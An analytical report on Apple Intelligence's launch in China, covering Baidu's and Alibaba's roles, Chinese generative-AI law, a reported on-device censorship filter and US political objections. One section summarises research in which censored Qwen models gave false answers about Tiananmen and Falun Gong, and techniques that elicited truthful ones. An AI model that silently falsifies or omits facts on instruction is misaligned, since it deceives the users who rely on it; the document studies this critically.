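Apple has said much less about Baidu than about Alibaba. The passages of its October announcement that 澎湃新闻 quotes name only Alibaba as a partner, and 凤凰网's longer summary mentions Qwen but not Baidu. As of 7 November, Apple's support page did not yet describe the Chinese arrangement. The omission is not strong evidence against Baidu's involvement. Apple had to explain Qwen because people must sign in and agree to use it, while a default search provider needs less explanation.

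On 15 July, the day the regulator published Apple's registration, a Baidu representative told the *South China Morning Post* that the company was working with Apple to develop AI features for Apple Intelligence in China. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. This is good evidence that the partnership exists, particularly because Alibaba owns the newspaper, which therefore had no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's role. But the quoted statement does not identify the features, and companies sometimes develop features they never release.

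A day later, 凤凰网 carried an article by the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 which said Baidu had confirmed that it was mainly responsible for the Siri voice assistant and visual search. The passage that Daring Fireball quotes contains no such detail, so 字母榜 may have combined Baidu's statement with the anonymous reports that appeared the same day.

#### Reports from unnamed sources

Those reports largely agree. In July, TechNode's sources said Baidu was developing an AI search function that could understand images and text, and was improving Siri for Chinese users. 钛媒体's *消息称百度为苹果 Apple 智能提供 AI 搜索功能* (2026) gave nearly the same account on 15 July, so the two may rest on the same source. In October, Bloomberg reported that Apple was working with Baidu on search and Siri-related functions, according to 凤凰网's *苹果AI平台12月登陆中国 与阿里百度合作 新Siri缺席* (2026). Apple declined to comment. On the same day,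 钛媒体 wrote that Apple would build Baidu's services into both Siri and Visual Intelligence.

The beta supports the claim that Baidu contributes to Visual Intelligence, but Baidu handles only the "Search" button there. Bloomberg first reported a larger role in February 2025, when it expected Baidu to manage both Visual Intelligence and search, according to BGR.

The tests do not support the part about Siri. One tester asked about an air fare, a question well suited to a search engine because it needs current information, but Siri showed an answer from Qwen. When a user declines to send a harder question to Qwen, Siri drops the request, although Baidu results would be an obvious alternative.

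Baidu's role in Siri has been reported but not confirmed. Baidu may still have a part that the testers could not see. It could supply facts for simple questions without Siri displaying Baidu's name, or its work could be meant for a later version of Siri.

#### The "Baidu Visual Search" text in iOS 27

The first technical sign of Baidu's involvement came in June, when the technology site One Jailbreak compared the first two betas of iOS 27. The second beta had a new component, SearchPartnerInferenceProvider, whose text included the words "Baidu Visual Search" (IT之家, *苹果iOS 27 Beta 2固件代码曝光，百度视觉搜索组件现身*, 2026). Baidu was the only partner named in the software. One Jailbreak interpreted the component as groundwork for outside search and AI providers, which Apple might vary by region.

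The words were a localized string, which is text that developers prepare for the system to display in the user's language. If One Jailbreak read the files correctly, the string shows that someone at Apple had prepared a place for Baidu's image search in iOS. This is stronger evidence than a rumour because Apple distributed the file.

A string does not prove that the function works, that Apple will release it or that the two companies have signed a contract. Developers prepare options they later drop and leave unused text in finished software. A string's age also does not reliably show how long a partnership has existed. This one was new in June 2026, but Bloomberg had reported Baidu's involvement 16 months earlier.

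The words "visual search" in the string fit Visual Intelligence but are not evidence that Baidu has a role in Siri. 钛媒体 therefore overstated the discovery in October when it treated it as verification that Baidu's services would go into both. The beta tests in November confirmed what the string had suggested about image search.

### The claim that Alibaba handles 65% and Baidu 35%

The most precise claim about how the work is divided comes from the same 字母榜 article, which says Qwen leads with about 65% of the tasks and Ernie (文心), Baidu's family of AI models, assists with about 35%. The article attributes the split to "foreign media" without naming an outlet.

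The claim conflicts with other reporting from the time. ChannelNews wrote in July that the companies had not revealed how they would divide responsibilities. 字母榜 itself acknowledged that Alibaba had not disclosed the details of its cooperation with Apple.

The figures also make little sense as a description of the whole product. They add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for Apple's own models, although those run most of the features. It is unclear what counts as a task, and Baidu's share depends on the definition. Suppose a user receives 40 notification summaries in a day, asks Qwen two questions and makes one image search through Baidu. Baidu has handled one of 43 tasks, or about 2%, far below the 35% figure. If only requests to Chinese partners count, its share is one in three, which is close to that figure.

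In July, Apple had not yet released the features in China, even to developers, so nobody could have measured their use. The split could at best have been a forecast or a term of an agreement.

Other parts of the article don't match what Apple has announced. 字母榜 expected that people would not need to register or sign in to use the built-in AI, that Qwen would make Image Playground available, and that Siri would be able to act across apps. The 65/35 split has no identifiable source, so it is unreliable.

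The iPhones' network access permits are another reason to doubt that Ernie has a large role. None of the three registration numbers that 澎湃新闻 lists for the iPhone Duo belongs to a Baidu model. If Ernie wrote a third of the answers, its number would probably be there too. Its absence is easier to explain if Baidu only finds existing pictures, since the regulation concerns services that generate content. This is an inference, because the ministry has not explained how it decides which models to include.

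### What the role is worth to Baidu

Baidu has good reason to want a place on the iPhone. Its share of the Chinese search market fell from about 87% in 2021 to 44.64% in April 2026, according to StatCounter figures that 字母榜 cites. 字母榜 blames competition from ByteDance, WeChat and the social network Xiaohongshu, and argues that Siri could be a lifeline for Baidu because more people now search by voice.

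The beta gives Baidu much less than that. Baidu gets only the image searches from people who open Visual Intelligence and choose "Search". It is the default for these searches, but users can pick another search service if they have a suitable app installed.

### Whether any other Chinese company takes part

爱范儿's tester discovered those alternatives by accident. Dewu, a Chinese shopping app installed on the phone, appeared in the list of search services and found similar items for sale. Guitar Wiz, a little-known guitar chord app, was also listed. The tester concluded that Apple had probably opened an interface that lets any developer connect an app's search function to Visual Intelligence.

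That would put Dewu in a different position from Alibaba and Baidu. Dewu's search works only for people who have its app, and its presence in the list does not show that Apple chose the company as a partner. But it does make "Search" more useful, because someone who photographs a pair of trainers could use Dewu to find a pair for sale, and someone who photographs a plant could use Baidu to look it up.

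The tester hoped that Taobao and Xiaohongshu would add the same support. If Taobao did, Alibaba would have a service alongside Baidu's in the "Search" list, as well as Qwen behind the "Ask" button.

No other Chinese company has a confirmed part in the AI features of the December release. Apple only considered DeepSeek and ByteDance as possible partners. The courier SF Express and the transport company Hello are available through the Qwen app, so their connection is with Alibaba.

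The supplier of the safety component is still officially unnamed. Text in the fifth beta of iOS 27 mentions a local company but doesn't identify it, as TechNode noted in August. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Alibaba does this work too.

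## Who controls what the AI may say

Chinese law makes the company that offers a generative AI service responsible for what the service produces. On a Chinese iPhone, Apple is most likely responsible for the features that run on its own models, and Alibaba for Qwen's answers. Text in a beta of iOS 27 indicates that a Chinese company supplies Apple with safety software that checks content on the phone. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that company is Alibaba, but neither Apple nor Alibaba has confirmed it. The published tests do not show what the software blocks.

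### What the law requires

Article 4 of the Interim Measures, the 2023 regulation on generative AI, requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the political system or split the country, harms national security or the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also prohibits false and harmful information. Some of these terms are very broad. Harm to the "national image", for example, could cover a critical essay as well as an invented scandal. Companies therefore have to guess what the regulator would prohibit, and it is safer for them to guess cautiously.

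A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and distributing it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If a user does something illegal with the service, the provider must warn or restrict that person, keep records and report the case. These duties suit a chatbot on a company's servers, but it is much less clear how Apple would discover illegal content produced by a model on someone's phone if the requests never leave the phone.

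A company must test a service before registering it. China's cybersecurity standards committee explained how in a February 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also prepares one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, and tests the model on at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

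The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a company cannot pass the test by making its model refuse everything political. The model has to answer them acceptably, and a low refusal rate therefore does not necessarily mean that a Chinese model answers freely. Apple has not published its model's results.

Separate rules on labels have applied since 1 September 2025. Text, pictures, recordings and videos made by AI must carry a visible label that identifies them as such, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The provider may supply a version without the visible label if a user asks for one, but must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. A picture from "Compose with Qwen" would presumably need both labels.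 It is less clear how the rules apply to an email that the user wrote and Apple's model only proofread. The published beta tests don't mention labels.

### Who answers for which output

Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes a provider legally responsible as a producer of online content, so it cannot defend itself by arguing that the model wrote the offending sentence. If Apple's model produces a forbidden sentence while rewriting a letter, the regulator would probably contact Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, which 快科技's *苹果iOS 27开发者预览版Beta 4发布* (2026) names as the registrant.

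Responsibility is less clear when Siri displays an answer from Qwen. The regulation counts a company as a provider even if it offers its model through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software use the model. Alibaba therefore remains responsible when the request comes from an iPhone. But the definition is broad and might also cover Apple, whose assistant suggests Qwen and shows the reply. Neither company has published the part of their agreement that would settle who bears the consequences if the regulator objects.

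PChome's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026) describes a notice that Qwen will handle a task. The notice also shows users whose model wrote the answer. Since April 2024, the Cyberspace Administration has told services to display the name and registration number of the model they use, so Apple may have had a regulatory reason to put Qwen's name in its menus.

If a Chinese partner supplies the safety component and it fails to block something it should have, the partner may have made the mistake, but Apple would have to answer for it because Apple holds the registration.

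### The filter that Bloomberg reported

In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building a system that would run on iPhones, iPads and Macs in China and analyze and modify Apple's AI models. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) describes it as an intermediary layer that would filter content as the government directed, without the user knowing. Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report* quotes a social media post by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman: "Alibaba is instead the censorship layer for China, per local laws". By "instead" he meant that Alibaba would not be running Apple's models.

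The Chinese government could ask for changes through Alibaba whenever it wanted to restrict what users see. AppleInsider's *Alibaba to manipulate Apple Intelligence output in China for censorship* reports that China requires Apple Intelligence to switch off when an update is available, so that phones don't keep answering under old rules.

Many outlets, including The Independent, carried this story, but they all relied on Bloomberg, so their accounts don't confirm one another. Bloomberg correctly reported that Baidu would have a part in Visual Intelligence, but it expected a launch as early as May 2025, about 19 months before the date Apple later promised. Gurman's description of Alibaba as a censorship layer was incomplete at best, because Alibaba also supplies Qwen, which writes its own answers.

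The summaries differ on what Alibaba's software would change. MacRumors refers to Apple's models, AppleInsider to their output. A system could control the content in several ways:

- It could check the request. If someone asked for text on a forbidden subject, the model would never receive the instruction.
- It could check the finished answer, then withhold it or replace part of it.
- It could change the model itself through training, so that the model avoids certain subjects or describes them in an approved way.

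A company can combine these methods. The last one would be consistent with the later Reuters report that Alibaba supported the training of Apple's China model, but Reuters did not establish that this support included any work on content. *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, an article in *The Next Web*, called the approval of that model a rare concession by Beijing. A filter from a Chinese company could have been part of what Apple offered in return, though no official document shows such a bargain.

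The choice of filtering method matters to users because Apple's own features mostly rework existing text. Suppose a user in Chengdu receives an email that mentions the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and taps "Summarize". If the filter blocks the request, the user gets no summary and will probably guess why. If it removes only the sentence about Tiananmen, the summary looks complete, and the user learns of the omission only by reading the email. Omissions from notification summaries would be worse, because people use them to decide which messages to open. There is no evidence that Apple's features do any of this. MacRumors' description of filtering that users don't notice would fit removing a sentence better than blocking the request.

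### The safety component in iOS 27

The developer @aaronp613 found the first sign of such a system in Apple's own software on 11 August 2026, according to DoNews. It was a privacy text for users in mainland China in the fifth beta of iOS 27. A local partner supplies the security mechanism to comply with Chinese law, and the phone downloads and updates it automatically.

The table compares this text with Bloomberg's report.

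| | Bloomberg, February 2025 | Text in iOS 27 beta 5, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the software | Alibaba | A local partner, unnamed |
| Where it runs | On the device | Apparently on the device, where the phone processes requests |
| Updates | Apple Intelligence switches off when one is available | Automatic |
| Government influence | The government can ask for changes through Alibaba | Compliance with Chinese law; no reported mention of government requests |
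| What the supplier receives | Not in the published summaries | No user requests |

The two sources are independent enough to support each other. Bloomberg relied on people who knew of the plan, and 18 months later Apple distributed a text that matches the central point of Bloomberg's report. They make it very likely that Apple planned to have a Chinese company supply the software that keeps Apple's models within the law, and to let that software change without a new version of iOS.

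They are weaker evidence that the company is Alibaba. Alibaba is the natural candidate, since Bloomberg named it and it helped with the China model, but a content moderation specialist could also do the work. Only Bloomberg reports that the government can request changes. A privacy text is unlikely to mention that power, so its absence there is only weak evidence against the report.

Automatic updates solve a problem specific to AI that runs on a phone. If a subject becomes sensitive overnight, the operator of an online chatbot can block it on its servers within minutes, but a model stored on millions of phones will keep answering as before until each phone receives new instructions. A small component that updates itself can deliver those instructions, and the rule that AppleInsider describes would cover the interval before they arrive. It isn't known whether that rule applies to the December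 release. If it does, someone who keeps a phone offline for a long trip might find the features switched off after reconnecting.

Software companies routinely update lists of malware or fraudulent websites automatically, and a safety component would also have to catch obscenity and instructions for violence, so automatic updating does not by itself indicate political control. This component differs in that users apparently cannot see what it blocks or when the list changes.

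Apple may have less freedom to change its own models. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* reports that the Chinese government must approve ongoing updates to them. The article gives no source, but the claim is plausible because a new model might fail tests that the old one passed. If so, the authorities would have a say before a model changes and whenever they want the filter changed. An improvement to the model might have to wait for approval, while a new restriction could reach phones the same day.

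#### What the authorities could learn

A filter on the phone can control an answer without revealing who asked. If the beta text is accurate, neither Apple nor the Chinese partner receives the user's request, so a person who asks Apple's model to rewrite a politically risky sentence may get nothing back but should not end up in a company's records. The text contains a promise of privacy but none of freedom from censorship.

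TechNode does not specify who would receive the anonymous, aggregated information that Apple collects. DoNews writes that the data will be "reported" in accordance with the law, using a Chinese verb (上报) that usually means reporting to a higher authority. But DoNews labels that item as AI-generated, so its choice of verb is poor evidence that the authorities would receive the data. Even if they did, they might learn, for example, how often the component intervened in a month, but not whose phone it was on.

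With Qwen, by contrast, Alibaba receives the question itself from a signed-in user, so it can link the records it must keep and the illegal use it must report to a particular person.

### What the iOS 27.3 betas show

The iOS 27.3 betas have revealed almost nothing more about who controls what the AI may say. 爱范儿's testers did not report trying a politically sensitive request with either Apple's models or Qwen. The Genmoji requests in DoNews' account, for instance, were for a panda in glowing sunglasses drinking iced coffee and a computer monitor weeping over its tenth round of revisions, neither of which a filter should have blocked.

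PChome reports that the phone has to download up to 7 GB of data before the user can turn on Apple Intelligence. The safety component may be part of that download, but Apple's notice doesn't specify the contents, and the models presumably take up most of the space.

爱范儿 also measured a delay of less than a second in Live Translation. The component may check translations too quickly for the speakers to notice, since a program that only classifies a sentence can be far smaller than one that translates it. It is equally possible that Apple does not filter translations at all. Translating a phone call differs from writing an essay because the words come from the person at the other end, and a missing sentence could cause a serious misunderstanding.

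Anyone with a supported Chinese iPhone could learn more by having Apple's model proofread, rewrite and summarize two paragraphs of the same length and style, one about a banned protest and one about a football match. An iPhone with the international version, set to the same language, would serve as a comparison. If only the Chinese phone refused or shortened the protest paragraph, and did so repeatedly, the likely cause would be a filter or special training. Repeating the test after a week might show whether the rules had changed in the background. A single refusal would be weak evidence, because Apple's models abroad also decline or mishandle some requests.

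### How Qwen treats political questions

9to5Mac reported that the Qwen models of 2025 were censored in line with Chinese government directives, but gave no measurements. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues asked downloadable Qwen3 models about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The models often gave false answers but occasionally answered the same kinds of question correctly. They had evidently learned the facts and later been trained not to repeat them. Several techniques, including first showing the model examples of candid replies, made truthful answers more common, but none eliminated false ones.

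In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Qwen was not tested, so these figures indicate what is common among Chinese chatbots rather than how often Qwen refuses. The Qwen3 results also show the risk of relying on refusals alone, because a model that answered every question falsely would have a refusal rate of zero.

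Neither study tested the service that Siri calls, and that service could answer differently for several reasons. The most important is that a company running a chatbot can check each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, while a downloaded model runs without those checks. Alibaba has a strong legal reason to check both, because the duties in China's Interim Measures apply to services for the public and not to a researcher running a model in a laboratory. A question that a downloaded Qwen answers might therefore get no reply on an iPhone.

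The companies have not said which versions of Qwen the service uses, so the models may not be the same either. Alibaba or Apple can also attach hidden instructions to each request, for instance on length or tone. If the service searches the web, its answers will depend partly on the pages it finds, which in China are also censored.

Most of these differences would make the service stricter than the downloadable models, so Qwen is unlikely to discuss Tiananmen more openly in Siri than on a researcher's computer. No one has measured how much stricter the service is or documented what users see when Qwen will not answer. Siri might show a refusal from Qwen, an error message or a change of subject.

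### Objections in Washington

American politicians objected to the partnership long before it launched. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that officials from the White House and the House of Representatives' select committee on China had asked Apple about the deal's terms, what data Alibaba would receive and whether Apple would make legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Apple's executives could not answer most of the questions at a meeting with the committee that March, according to the newspaper's sources.

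Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of the House Intelligence Committee, called the deal "extremely disturbing" and warned that Apple could be helping a company with close ties to the Chinese Communist Party, iDrop News reported. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States was in an AI race with China and that American companies should not help Chinese ones advance faster.

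iDrop News also described a fear that China could develop its AI with personal data from US citizens. As Apple has designed the release, this is the weakest of the objections. An American who visits Shanghai with a US iPhone and a US account should not have Qwen at all. Americans could still be affected indirectly, for instance if a friend in China photographs their letter and asks Qwen about it, but that would be a small and haphazard source of data.

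Allen's objection is harder to dismiss. If Alibaba keeps its pledge not to train on requests, it gives up the most direct way iPhone users could improve Qwen. It still gains a place in the system software of China's iPhones, a link to its own app, and whatever it learned from working with Apple's engineers. But Chinese phone makers already offer AI features, and Alibaba would keep developing Qwen without Apple. The partnership probably helps Alibaba's business more than its research.

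#### The Pentagon's list

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. The list, which Congress created in Section 1260H of a defense law for 2021, covers companies operating in the United States that the Pentagon considers part of China's military or contributors to its defense industry.

The listing's main legal effect is on the Pentagon's own purchases. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services through others either, with some exceptions. The listing does not freeze Alibaba's assets or forbid American companies to work with it, so Apple can lawfully continue the partnership. The 2027 ban should hardly affect Apple's own sales to the Pentagon, because iPhones sold in the United States do not include the Qwen integration.

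The listing is still a political risk because it gives Apple's critics an official finding to cite, and Congress could attach further restrictions to the list. So far, the listing has not stopped the deal, which Apple formally announced four months later.

Alibaba had rejected the label of Chinese military company in February 2026, when the Pentagon published a list that included Alibaba and withdrew the list almost at once. The company said it took no part in any strategy to merge civilian and military technology, and threatened legal action. Its answer to concerns about data is the pledge not to train on users' requests.

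Apple has said much less. In its October announcement, it partly answered the lawmakers' question about data by saying that users have to agree before anything goes to Qwen. It has published nothing comparable on the other two questions, the terms of the deal and its commitments to Chinese regulators. Neither company has publicly explained who decides what the safety component blocks.
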